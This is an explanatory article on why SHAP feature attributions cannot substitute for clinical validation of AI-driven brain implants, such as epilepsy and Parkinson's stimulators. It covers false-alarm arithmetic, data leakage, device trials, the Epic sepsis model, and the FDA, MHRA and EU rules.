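These counts show what came up in interviews of about half an hour, so they are not estimates of what clinicians in general think. Schopp and colleagues recommend feature importance and SHAP adapted to clinical use, and some clinicians responded well to them. But the interviews give more support to the clinicians' other requests, which were to know whether the training data included patients like theirs, what the system would do with its output, and whether trials had shown that patients benefit.

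Many also said they would trust a system whose recommendations matched their own reasoning or "gut feeling". But a model can agree with an expert for bad reasons, which is also the weakness of a neurologist's approval of a SHAP chart.

In one of the interviews, a clinician described a research project in which expert review did succeed. The algorithm's predictions relied on the level of a hormone. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician recognised the hormone as a stand-in for a drug that only very sick patients received. The clinician knew what the hormone meant and had time to think about it. Schopp and colleagues point out that brain signals are harder to interpret, since most clinicians have no training in reading them and cannot easily link them to symptoms. A neurologist who sees a high score for "gamma power, contact 3" may not know what that signal means for the patient.

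### Where an explanation could protect a patient

How much an explanation can help depends on who makes the decision and when. Suppose the epilepsy implant's software only suggests which stored recordings contain a seizure, and a neurologist reviews each suggestion. An explanation could then act as a safeguard, because the neurologist can reject a suggestion before it affects treatment. The trials suggest that the neurologist should read the recording first and that the display should show the explanation next to the raw signal. The developer should also plant wrong suggestions during testing and count how many the neurologists reject with and without explanations.

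Clinicians have more time when they program the implant at a clinic visit, the setting NeuroXplain is designed for. Two of the clinicians Schopp and colleagues interviewed said that they or their colleagues often find the settings of some stimulators by trial and error. An explanation could suggest what to test. If SHAP attributes the mealtime alarms to gamma power, the clinician can ask the patient to chew while the detector runs, then adjust the detector if it fires.

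An explanation is less useful for judging whether a proposed setting will reduce seizures, because that may take months to find out. None of the trials described here tested whether explanations help clinicians choose stimulation settings, so any benefit at these visits is speculative.

When the implant stimulates by itself, an explanation comes too late to stop a pulse and can help only in testing before release or in later reviews of alarms. The clinicians interviewed asked for hard limits on such systems, particularly where a wrong decision could be dangerous, such as while the patient is driving.

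A developer could also build attributions into the device's rules. For example, the implant could withhold a pulse when a single electrode accounts for almost all of the alarm score. But some seizures begin at a single electrode, which the rule would leave untreated. The developer would have to test the rule on recorded seizures and electrode faults, like any other part of the detector.

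## What must be tested that an explanation cannot show?

A SHAP chart contains no error rates or patient outcomes, so a developer has to measure them separately. The developer has to run the device on patients whose data were not used to develop it, time its pulses, check what it does when its wires are disconnected, and follow patients who use it. Two marketed brain implants have gone through clinical trials of this kind, but these trials support narrower claims than "this device is safe".

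### False triggers per day

Suppose tests show that the epilepsy implant's detector has a specificity of 99.9%, meaning that it stays silent in 999 of every 1,000 seizure-free seconds. It makes one decision a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the expected number of false triggers in a seizure-free day is

$$86{,}400 \times (1 - 0.999) \approx 86$$

The detector would need a specificity of about 99.9988% to raise only one false alarm a day. A SHAP chart does not show specificity, because calculating it requires knowing which alarms were false.

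Seizures are rare by comparison. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013) for NeuroPace's RNS System covers patients who average three or more disabling seizures a month. A patient who had three in a month would get about 2,600 false triggers that month. Even if the detector caught every seizure, fewer than one trigger in 800 would be for a real one.

How much this matters depends on what a trigger does. The FDA notes that the RNS System is not a seizure detection device. Clinicians set it to respond to abnormal activity that may never become a seizure, and patients seldom notice the bursts of stimulation. For such a device, 86 unneeded bursts a day might do little harm, whereas a bedside alarm that woke a parent 86 times would be useless. Chen and colleagues point out that doctors merge consecutive false windows into one alarm, so the number of false windows is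 only an upper limit on the number of false alarms.

### How many trials without a failure are enough?

For a rarer and more serious failure, such as the implant freezing in the middle of a pulse, the safety board might want evidence that it happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, a perfect run must have at most a 5% chance of occurring when $p$ is really 1 in 1,000:

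$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

The developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the required number at roughly $3/p$, where $p$ is the failure rate to be ruled out. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but successive windows from one patient are not. Three thousand one-second windows make up only 50 minutes of recording, during which the patient has the same electrodes, the same medication and much the same background rhythm. A detector that classifies one window correctly will therefore probably classify the next one correctly too. The recording provides almost no information about how the detector would perform on a different patient whose seizures look unusual.

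A standard correction gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If each patient contributes $m$ windows, then $n$ windows are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Here $\rho$ measures how alike the results are for two windows from the same patient, from 0 (no more alike than windows from different patients) to 1 (always the same). Suppose the developer tests 300 windows from each of ten patients and sees no failures.

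| Similarity within a patient ($\rho$) | Independent windows the test is worth | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 752 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 97 | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even slight similarity between windows from the same person weakens the claim considerably, and adding more windows from the same ten people helps little. In its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA warns that ignoring repeated measurements can make confidence intervals too narrow. One remedy is to recompute the result many times on random samples of patients, including all of each sampled patient's windows, instead of sampling windows individually.

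### Why the data must be split by patient

Similar windows can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. The easiest way to create a test set is to shuffle all the windows and set aside, say, a tenth of them. Most test windows then have close neighbours in the training data, sometimes from the same seizure, so the model can do well by recognising a patient or seizure it has already seen.

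The effect is largest when all of a patient's windows have the same label. Suppose half the people in a dataset have Alzheimer's disease. A model that had learned only to tell the individuals apart would label every shuffled test window correctly, because each person's label was in the training data, but it would do no better than chance on new people. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire et al., 2024) compared the two ways of splitting EEG data. Its network for detecting Alzheimer's disease was almost perfect when the same people appeared in training and testing, but little better than chance on new people.

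Chen and colleagues cite a survey of seizure prediction in which more than 96% of papers used a lax method, either shuffling the data or training and testing on the same patient. Their own system, tested on new patients, had an AUC of 0.74 on the recordings from young people and 0.70 on a second set from 14 adults. An earlier network by Jemal and colleagues, also tested on new patients, scored 0.69 on the first set and 0.48 on the second, which is slightly worse than guessing. Vieira and colleagues' detector was right for 97% of windows, but these came from the six patients it had trained on. The way the data were split explains only part of that gap, because detecting a seizure is much easier than predicting one. Nobody can say how large that part is without testing the detector on new patients.

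Chen and colleagues are also unusually candid about their statistics. They got 25 results by dividing the patients into five groups and training the system with five random seeds for each. Because the five results within a group come from the same test patients, they repeated their significance test with only the five group averages. All five averages were above the earlier network's 0.69. If the two systems were equally good, the probability of this would be 1 in 32, which is the lowest that the test can give with five groups.

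Training on the patient's own recordings is sometimes legitimate. Clinicians adjust the RNS System to each patient, and a learned detector could adapt in the same way. The developer then has to train on earlier seizures and test on later ones, because the device in use will have to detect seizures that occur after those it was trained on.

### New hospitals, later months and poor signals

New patients from the same hospital are still an easy test, because the hospital records them with the same amplifiers and marks seizures in the same way. The FDA recommends test data from sites not used in development, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also asks for results by subgroup, including age, sex, disease type and recording equipment, because a device can perform well on average and still be unsafe for some groups.

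A brain signal also changes after surgery. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* that the operation itself temporarily suppresses the beta rhythm that adaptive stimulators follow. They advise waiting about four weeks or longer before using the rhythm to set up a device. After that, its strength is generally stable for months or years, but it varies within and between days and drifts with medication, so clinicians need to review the device's thresholds periodically. The problem seems worse for implanted brain-computer interfaces. Lampert and colleagues describe inconsistent long-term performance as scar tissue forms, signals degrade and users adapt. A test on recordings from the first month would miss most of these changes.

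Developers also need to test the device on bad signals, including the ones it rejects. The FDA gives the example of two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease. One app rejects more photographs as low in quality, and it looks more accurate because many of those photographs are simply difficult cases. The same could happen if the epilepsy implant recorded 1,000 seizures, discarded 200 recordings as too noisy and detected 760 of the other 800 seizures. The developer could report a sensitivity of 95%, but the implant would have treated only 76% of the seizures. Seizures often come with violent movement, so the noisy recordings may include some of the worst ones. The FDA recommends counting the discarded cases and recalculating the results as if the model had got them all wrong.

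Poor signals are already a practical problem for adaptive stimulators. Koeglsperger and colleagues warn that heartbeats and movement can contaminate the beta band and wrongly trigger or suppress stimulation. Safeguards in current devices, such as smoothing the signal and limiting its amplitude, do not deal adequately with movement.

### Bench tests and limits on current

Much of the evidence for the RNS System does not concern its detection rule. According to the FDA, engineers subjected the implant to a shock equivalent to a 19.5-inch drop, checked its titanium case for leaks and repeatedly flexed its leads. They also confirmed that a single fault would not heat the implant by more than 2°C.

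The most important limit is on electric charge, because too much of it in a small area can damage tissue. The RNS System allows at most 25 microcoulombs per square centimetre in each phase of a pulse. An electrode with a surface of 0.079 square centimetres can therefore deliver at most about 2 microcoulombs per phase (25 × 0.079). Charge is current multiplied by time, so a phase at the maximum current of 11.5 milliamps can last at most about 0.17 milliseconds, and a phase that lasts a full millisecond is limited to about 2 milliamps. The charge limit protects the patient whether the detector is right or wrong, and an engineer can verify it by measuring the output.

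Patients also need a way to stop the device. Holding a magnet over the RNS implant suppresses stimulation while the magnet stays there. With Medtronic's adaptive stimulator, patients can pause the adaptive function, and the device returns to a fixed level the clinician has chosen.

Bench tests can also reveal faults that ordinary recordings would not. Equipment that reads electronic tags can cause an artefact in the RNS implant's brain recording that triggers stimulation. The FDA accepted this risk because the pulses would stay within the range the physician had set, and the labelling warns doctors and patients about it. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) describes a similar weakness in Medtronic's adaptive stimulator. If a patient has two implanted stimulators, one may sense the other's pulses and adjust to them instead of to brain activity. The instructions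 therefore tell clinicians not to use the adaptive function in such patients. SHAP scores from a patient with one stimulator would not have revealed this problem.

Timing tests need to cover the slowest cases as well as the average. Chen and colleagues' system averages 48 milliseconds per pass, and 95% of passes take no more than 62 milliseconds. At one pass every ten seconds, the remaining 5% amounts to 432 passes a day. Their ten-second window leaves plenty of time, but a device that has to respond within a fraction of a second would need a guaranteed maximum processing time.

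### The RNS pivotal trial

Bench tests cannot show that stimulation helps patients, so NeuroPace ran a randomised trial in 191 patients with epilepsy that drugs had not controlled. Surgeons implanted the device in all of them, but it stimulated only about half during the blinded period. Neither the patients nor the doctor who assessed them knew who was receiving stimulation. NeuroPace explains that a second doctor at each hospital programmed the devices to keep the first unaware. The blinded period ended five months after surgery, and everyone then received stimulation.

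Seizures fell by 37.9% in the group that received stimulation and 17.3% in the sham group, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeuroPace's RNS System*. Some of the sham group would probably have improved anyway, because people tend to join a trial when their seizures are unusually frequent, and surgery or the expectation of benefit may also have helped. Without the sham group, NeuroPace could have credited the whole 37.9% to stimulation, when only about 21 percentage points can reasonably be attributed to it.

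*Responsive cortical stimulation for the treatment of medically intractable partial epilepsy* (Morrell, 2011) reports no difference in adverse events between the two groups during the blinded period, so stimulation added no harm detectable in 191 people over a few months. The surgery did cause harm. About one patient in 20 had bleeding inside the skull, and a similar share had an infection at the implant site. Patients deciding whether to have the implant need those figures, which no analysis of the detector could provide.

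NeuroPace followed the patients for two years, and 230 people entered a further seven-year study. The nine years of follow-up total more than 1,900 patient-years, according to NeuroPace (2025). But by the rule of three, a harm that never occurred in 1,900 patient-years could still occur as often as about once in every 630 patient-years.

NeurologyLive (2026) reports on a larger study that began after approval. It enrolled 343 people at 32 US centres, and 324 of them received the implant. Three-year interim results show sustained reductions in seizures and a favourable safety profile. The study has no control group, so it is weaker evidence that the device works than the sham comparison was, but it is better evidence about how patients do in routine care.

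### The ADAPT-PD trial

ADAPT-PD tested Medtronic's adaptive stimulator in people with Parkinson's disease who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. The main group had 68 patients. After a month on their usual settings, those who could tolerate both adaptive modes used each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which. They could then continue with their preferred mode for about ten months. The main outcome was "good" time, the hours when symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements. Patients recorded this in a diary every half hour.

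A patient counted as a success if adaptive stimulation reduced good time by no more than two hours a day, and the goal was success in at least half of patients. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease*, the trial's main publication, reports that both modes met that goal. The table adds figures from Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)* and from Koeglsperger and colleagues.

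| | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Patients evaluated | 35 | 40 |
| Met the goal | 79% | 91% |
| Average change in good time per day | +0.6 hours | +1.3 hours |
| Patients with more good time / less | 13 / 16 | 22 / 13 |
| Patients with side effects from stimulation | 8 | 5 |

These results are encouraging, but the goal was easy to reach. A mode would have scored 100% even if every patient had lost an hour and a half of good time a day. The FDA also notes that the two-hour limit was a change made after the fact, and that this rules out formal statistical confirmation of the result. But the new limit was stricter than the old one, which probably explains why *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement* had earlier reported higher success rates of 92% and 95%.

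The percentages also leave out many of the people who enrolled. Twenty-three of the 68 left before the evaluation, mostly because of the screening criteria or for personal reasons, and the analysis of each mode excluded patients who had found it unacceptable. The 91% of 40 patients is therefore about 36 of the 68 who enrolled. Patients also knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, which may have influenced their diary entries. Medtronic acknowledges that it cannot conclude adaptive stimulation is superior.

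Side effects were most common while clinicians were adjusting the settings, when 12 patients had worse Parkinson's symptoms and 13 had involuntary movements. Reprogramming resolved all but one of the stimulation-related problems in that phase. No serious device-related events occurred through long-term follow-up, which 44 patients entered, but with so few people the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 1 in 15.

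*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* concludes that the treatment is tolerable, effective and safe for people who were stable on continuous stimulation. That seems fair if "effective" means "usually not much worse, and better for some". The trial gave no way to predict which patients would do worse, and Koeglsperger and colleagues report that patients were nearly as likely to choose a mode that reduced their good time as one that increased it. Patients may value something the diary does not record, such as steadier symptoms, so a developer should measure more than one outcome.

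### What happens when validation is thin

The best-known failure of this kind involved advisory software rather than an implant. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, supplied a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had access to it before any large independent test appeared. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported such a test, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

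Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the hospital stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. A SHAP chart for such a model could easily look sound, because fever, heart rate and blood tests have well-known links to sepsis.

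In 2022, the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changing its definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. A second Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), evaluated the original model using records from before the overhaul. Its AUC was 0.62 when the researchers used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about the level of guessing when they also excluded scores recorded after clinicians began to suspect sepsis. The model seems to have learned partly from the clinicians' own actions, such as ordering tests. Neither study shows how well the revised model works.

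An attribution might have helped in this case. A high score for an action that doctors take when they already suspect sepsis would have been a reason to check the timing. But measuring how many patients the model missed still required comparing its alerts with patients' outcomes.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA were involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without reported clinical validation accounted for a disproportionate share of the recalls.

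This association does not prove that more validation would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, so commercial pressure or wider use may explain part of the pattern. A recall can also mean that a company found and fixed a problem quickly. Still, a clinical study before release has a good chance of finding measurement errors that would otherwise appear within months.

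### Using attributions to guide tests and monitoring

Attributions can help a developer decide what to test first. Suppose the team wants to test the epilepsy implant during ten everyday activities, at five levels of electrical noise, with all four electrode contacts working and with every possible loss of one or two. That makes 550 combinations (10 activities × 5 noise levels × 11 contact conditions). If SHAP shows that gamma power drives most alarms, the team should start with chewing and other activities that tense the muscles near the electrodes.

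Engineers should use the scores only to decide the order of the tests, not to skip any. The electrode beside the jaw muscles scored zero whenever the jaw was still, but a break in its wire would set off a continuous alarm. An engineer who tested only the high-scoring electrodes might have missed this fault.

Grouping stored alarms by their SHAP scores can also help a neurologist choose which ones to review. If 30 out of 1,000 alarms come from one faulty electrode, a random sample of 50 has about a 21% chance of missing them all, whereas a few alarms from each group would almost certainly include some. Sampling from each group over-represents unusual alarms, so the developer has to weight each group by its size before estimating the overall false-alarm rate.

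The FDA advises manufacturers to monitor a device's performance and inputs for changes after release. It notes that users may be less likely to notice a decline in performance when a device is highly automated, as an implant that acts by itself is. Changes in the inputs are much easier to monitor than changes in performance, because the implant produces new feature values every second, whereas measuring performance requires a neurologist to mark the seizures in a batch of recordings, which may take weeks.

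But checking many inputs produces false warnings. If the developer tests 32 features every month, each with a 5% chance of a false warning, the average will be 1.6 false warnings per patient per month. SHAP scores can rank the warnings by their effect on the output. In a weighted-sum detector, a shift of 0.2 in a feature with a weight of 2 changes the output by 0.4, while a shift of 3 in a feature with a weight of 0.01 changes it by only 0.03.

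Monitoring the inputs cannot detect a change in the seizures themselves, so the developer also needs a neurologist to review a random sample of recordings at fixed intervals and mark any seizures. The sample needs to include stretches when the implant never fired.

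## What do regulators ask manufacturers to explain, and what to prove?

Medical device regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union ask manufacturers to tell users what a device does and how far to rely on it, and separately to show with tests and clinical data that it is safe. They do not require SHAP or any other attribution method. An attribution may help explain the device to users, but it does not replace the tests and clinical data. For some advisory software in the United States, however, the explanation can affect whether the regulator reviews the product at all.

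| | What users need to be told | What the manufacturer of an implant has to demonstrate | Are attributions required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | What the device is for, how to use it and what its limits are | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | No |
| United Kingdom | Clear information suited to each kind of user | Safety and performance, with a clinical evaluation | No, but one guide recommends "feature weightings" where possible |
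| European Union | Enough to interpret the device's output and oversee it | Safety and performance, usually with a clinical investigation | No |

### How a brain implant reaches the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a device in Class III, the highest, needs premarket approval, which requires its manufacturer to develop clinical evidence. NeuroPace and Medtronic both went through this process for their brain implants, and the developer of the epilepsy implant would have to do the same.

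Most AI devices take an easier route to market. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 of them by June 2026, most through 510(k), a procedure for moderate-risk devices. It requires the manufacturer to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. FDA authorisation of an AI product therefore does not mean that anyone ran a trial like the ones for the two implants.

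Developers want to retrain learned detectors, but a manufacturer that changes an approved device generally has to file a supplement with the FDA. Since 2022, US law has allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will assess them. If a change follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective, the manufacturer doesn't need to file a supplement.

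For the epilepsy implant, such a plan might allow yearly retraining if the new version detects at least as many seizures as the old one, with no more false alarms, on recordings set aside for testing. Requiring only an unchanged SHAP ranking would be much worse. Caraker and colleagues showed that rankings can change when accuracy does not, so this requirement would reject some good versions. It would also accept a version that used the same features but missed more seizures.

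### Explaining a device to its users

The FDA's most detailed advice on AI devices is the draft guidance of January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA had put the final version on its B-list, for documents it would publish if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers. In FDA guidance, "should" means a recommendation, and a manufacturer may meet the law in another way.

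In the draft's Appendix B, the FDA defines transparency as communicating relevant information about a device's performance and design to the right people, in a form they can understand and act on. Packaging, training, alarms and screen displays can all contribute. The FDA accepts that explainability tools can be valuable too, but warns that they could "significantly mislead users" unless manufacturers design them well and validate them for the intended users. It therefore advises manufacturers to test their explanations.

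Under this advice, a SHAP display is one more part of the device that needs evidence. If the developer added a SHAP chart to the screen clinicians use to program the epilepsy implant, they would have to find out whether clinicians read the chart correctly, and should include cases in which the detector is wrong.

The FDA also cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. If the detector missed half of the seizures that begin during sleep, a warning in the manual would help the clinician choose a treatment, but it would not stop any of those seizures.

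Appendix D covers models that nobody can fully explain. The FDA writes that a user can follow a simple decision tree, but that it may not be feasible to convey the whole basis of a complex neural network's recommendation, even with full information about its inputs and weights. Users may then be unable to check the output themselves. The FDA expects checking to be harder when a decision is urgent, no biological mechanism is evident or the model changes through updates. A seizure detector that retrains itself could meet all three conditions.

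For such models, the FDA recommends checking whether users can find, understand and apply the information they need. It does not conclude that manufacturers should avoid the models or attach an attribution to them. For a complex device, the manufacturer might run a small clinical study that records how users interpreted each output and what they did next. This would test an explanation far better than asking clinicians whether they liked it.

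### What counts as performance validation

Appendix C covers the evidence that the device works. The FDA lists measures of accuracy for different kinds of output, including sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and calibration plots, but does not list feature attributions.

Much of the appendix is about preventing developers from fooling themselves. They should fix the study protocol and statistical plan before the validation study starts, and should not adjust the model after seeing the results. The people who build the model should have no access to the test data during development, which would rule out using SHAP on the test data to choose a detector's inputs, as Vieira and colleagues did. Using attributions this way can contaminate a validation study even when the scores are correct.

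The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare a confidence limit, not just the measured result, with the performance goal. Suppose the developer promises a sensitivity of at least 90% and records one seizure from each patient in the study.

| Seizures detected | Measured sensitivity | 95% confidence interval | Is the lower limit above 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 of 50 | 92% | 81% to 97% | No |
| 460 of 500 | 92% | 89% to 94% | No |
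| 920 of 1,000 | 92% | 90.2% to 93.5% | Yes |

Every row has the same measured sensitivity and could have the same SHAP chart, but only the largest study supports the promised performance. A developer who cannot recruit 1,000 patients would have to promise lower performance or build a better detector.

The FDA also recommends, where practical, a precision study in which several people measure the same patient with several copies of the device. For a detector worn on the scalp, two technicians could each fit the electrodes and compare the alarm scores. If the scores differed widely, the fitting might be the cause, and a SHAP chart made from one technician's recordings would not reveal the problem. The FDA accepts that some devices cannot be tested this way, for example because the patient's condition changes from moment to moment.

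For devices that treat patients, the FDA describes randomised studies with a sham group, where these are ethical and feasible. NeuroPace's comparison of active and inactive implants was one such study.

### Extra demands on closed-loop devices

Devices that act on their own measurements, such as automatic insulin pumps and ventilators, can go wrong in ways that a diagnostic program cannot. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is final guidance on such devices, but it only partly covers the epilepsy implant. The FDA notes that brain stimulators may raise additional issues, such as long-term use, and it makes no specific recommendations on machine learning. It asks manufacturers to discuss the design and testing of learned controllers with the agency beforehand.

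The guidance treats opacity as a safety issue. The FDA lists "lack of operational transparency" as a possible hazard of automation, along with flawed algorithms and automation bias. It adds that a controller's design affects how well people can understand it, and therefore which methods can verify it. For a controller that uses machine learning, the manufacturer should describe the model, the training process, the patients in the data and how the data were divided between training and testing. The manufacturer could include a SHAP chart with this description, but the FDA does not ask for one.

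Most of the advice concerns hazards and tests.

| Source of the hazard | Examples from the FDA | A possible test for the epilepsy implant |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Responses that vary between people, or change with disease or other treatments | Simulate patients who respond weakly or have started a new drug |
| The device | Noise, a failed sensor, delays, or more or less energy than the controller ordered | Cut off one electrode during a detection and measure the pulse that follows |
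| The user | Too much trust in automation, less awareness of the patient's state, loss of skill | Introduce a fault during a programming session and see whether the clinician notices |

The FDA wants manufacturers to specify how the whole system should respond and then check the response under disturbances. One measure of the response is overshoot. If an adaptive stimulator should raise its current from 2 to 3 milliamps but reaches 3.2 before settling at 3, it has overshot by 20% of the intended change. In a device with a single input, like Medtronic's, SHAP would attribute the whole output to that input whether or not the device overshot.

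Engineers can run many of these tests without a patient. They can simulate the whole system on a computer, or connect the real device to a simulated patient, which the FDA calls hardware-in-the-loop testing. The simulated patient has to be realistic. The FDA expects engineers to generally use one patient model to design the controller and another, often more detailed, to evaluate it. They should check the model against data not used to build it. They also have to measure and allow for any delays the connecting equipment adds, so that they don't attribute a late pulse to the implant when the test bench caused it.

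Even a controller whose rules anyone can read needs this kind of testing. The FDA gives the example of a clinical study in which staff adjust an infusion once an hour using a fixed table. A controller might apply the same table far more often. Every rule would be familiar to a doctor, but the drug might not have time to act before the next adjustment. The manufacturer would have to investigate whether the faster schedule was safe.

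The device also needs a fallback mode that it enters after detecting a fault. The epilepsy implant might stop stimulating, while a stimulator for Parkinson's disease might return to a fixed current. The right choice is a medical question because it depends on what happens to the patient when treatment stops.

### When an explanation keeps software out of FDA review

Explanations have more legal weight for software that only advises a health professional. A 2016 US law excludes such software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. The table applies the criteria to a program that marks possible seizures in stored EEG for a neurologist to review.

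| Criterion | Does the seizure-marking program meet it? |
|---|---|
| It does not process medical images or signals from the body | No, because EEG is such a signal |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines | No, because the FDA treats a continuous signal differently from this kind of information |
| It supports a professional's decision without directing it | Possibly |
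| It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently | Possibly |

The program fails the criterion on signals, so it remains a device under FDA oversight no matter how well the developer explains its output, with a SHAP chart or otherwise. The same is true of the implant, which also acts without a professional.

The fourth criterion matters for software that works from ordinary medical records. The FDA recommends meeting it with a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected values for the patient. The FDA thinks it helps if the professional can see how the logic applied to that patient, which is the closest it comes here to asking for a local explanation. SHAP might supply part of one. But the FDA also wants the software's recommendation to rest on information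 whose meaning the professional can be expected to understand, and blood pressure would qualify more easily than gamma power at a particular electrode contact.

The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided that the software meets the other criteria. If the same software predicted trouble within the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight because, in the FDA's view, a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the prediction. The National Law Review notes that the FDA has removed most of the older wording under which urgency made software fail the third criterion automatically, so urgency now counts mainly under the fourth.

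Under this arrangement, an explanation does not serve as evidence in a safety review, because software that meets all the criteria does not undergo FDA device review. Yet a professional who can review the basis of a recommendation may still miss its errors, as Jabbour and colleagues' trial showed. The FDA discusses automation bias in the guidance and says that some developers may need to test whether their explanation permits an independent review, but the trials suggest that most should.

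The FDA is considering more testing for the models that are hardest to explain. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The paper proposes assessing these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, and monitoring them after release. Comments closed in October. The proposals impose no duties yet, but they suggest that when a system's internal workings are obscure, the FDA is willing to evaluate it by what it can do.

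### What the UK regulator has said about SHAP

British device law requires a clinical evaluation for an implant, and an independent body has to assess the manufacturer's evidence before the device goes on sale. The best-known British statement about SHAP is in a much less formal document, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK. The report covers an online workshop on explainability that the MHRA held in March 2025 as part of AI Airlock, a programme in which it explores real products with their developers. The report states that it is not a formal policy position.

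The MHRA writes there that SHAP can help developers check a model and can give regulators confidence that "decisions are based on real data rather than guesses". A developer could easily quote this in support of a SHAP bar chart, but reliance on real data is a very low standard. The COVID-19 networks that responded to the letters on an X-ray also used real data. A regulator needs to know whether the data are relevant to the disease and whether the decisions are good enough.

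The workshop's example, OncoFlow, was also quite unlike an implant. It extracts information from a cancer patient's records and matches it with treatment guidelines so that a team of clinicians can consider the options. Its SHAP chart showed which words in a clinical report most affected what the software extracted. A developer can compare that extraction with the original report, and a clinician can reject a bad suggestion, but no one can do either in the moment before an implant stimulates.

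Participants in the workshop questioned the reliability and complexity of SHAP and similar methods, and pointed out that the factors a method identifies may not match clinical reasoning. They also observed that SHAP and LIME rely on models of their own, which also need explaining. This is certainly true of conditional SHAP, which has to estimate how the features depend on one another.

Two of the remedies participants favoured are weaker than they sound: comparing several methods to see whether they agree, and checking the results against what clinicians find plausible. Methods can agree because they all miss the same problem, as Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment suggested, and clinicians may find a chart convincing even when the detector is bad. The participants' other proposal, to test explanation tools carefully with the people who will use them, is more useful and closer to the FDA's advice.

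The MHRA also describes a guide, BS/AAMI 34971:2023, that comes closer to recommending attributions. It explains how to apply ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, to machine learning. It defines explainability as the property of presenting the important factors in a decision in a way that people can understand. According to the MHRA's summary, explanations should include feature weightings where possible. For a model that uses body mass index, cholesterol and blood pressure, the manufacturer would reveal how the model uses each one and how much importance it gives them.

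SHAP is one way to do this, but "feature weightings" could mean several things. In a detector that adds up weighted inputs, the term could mean the weights themselves. If an engineer changes the unit of one input from microvolts to millivolts, its weight must become 1,000 times larger to give the same output, while its SHAP score stays the same. A manufacturer that reports weightings should therefore state what they measure and, for SHAP, which baseline and version it used.

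The guide also allows for models that nobody can fully explain, but the manufacturer should then justify using one and take suitable steps to reduce the risk. For the epilepsy implant, the justification might be that a learned detector caught more seizures than a readable one in the same patients. The steps could include a limit on current and a magnet that lets the patient stop stimulation. This seems sensible, because the manufacturer is expected to provide evidence of a benefit and protection that works even if nobody understands the model's error.

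### Clinical evidence and the AI Act in the European Union

Two EU laws apply to a brain implant that contains a learned model. One is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which places active implants in its highest risk class. The manufacturer must evaluate the device clinically. This usually requires a clinical investigation in patients, with exemptions for cases such as some modifications of a device the same manufacturer already sells. An independent organisation called a notified body reviews the evidence. Under the regulation, software must also perform reliably and repeatably, and manufacturers must reduce the risks from a single fault, such as a broken electrode wire, as far as possible.

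The same law requires instructions for use, a card that tells the patient which implant they have, and a public summary of safety and clinical performance, but none of these documents has to include feature attributions.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties that sound more like a demand for explanations. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that a notified body has to assess. A learned seizure detector in an implant would therefore be high-risk. A detector that only follows rules written by people may fall outside the Act, because the Act is not meant to cover such systems.

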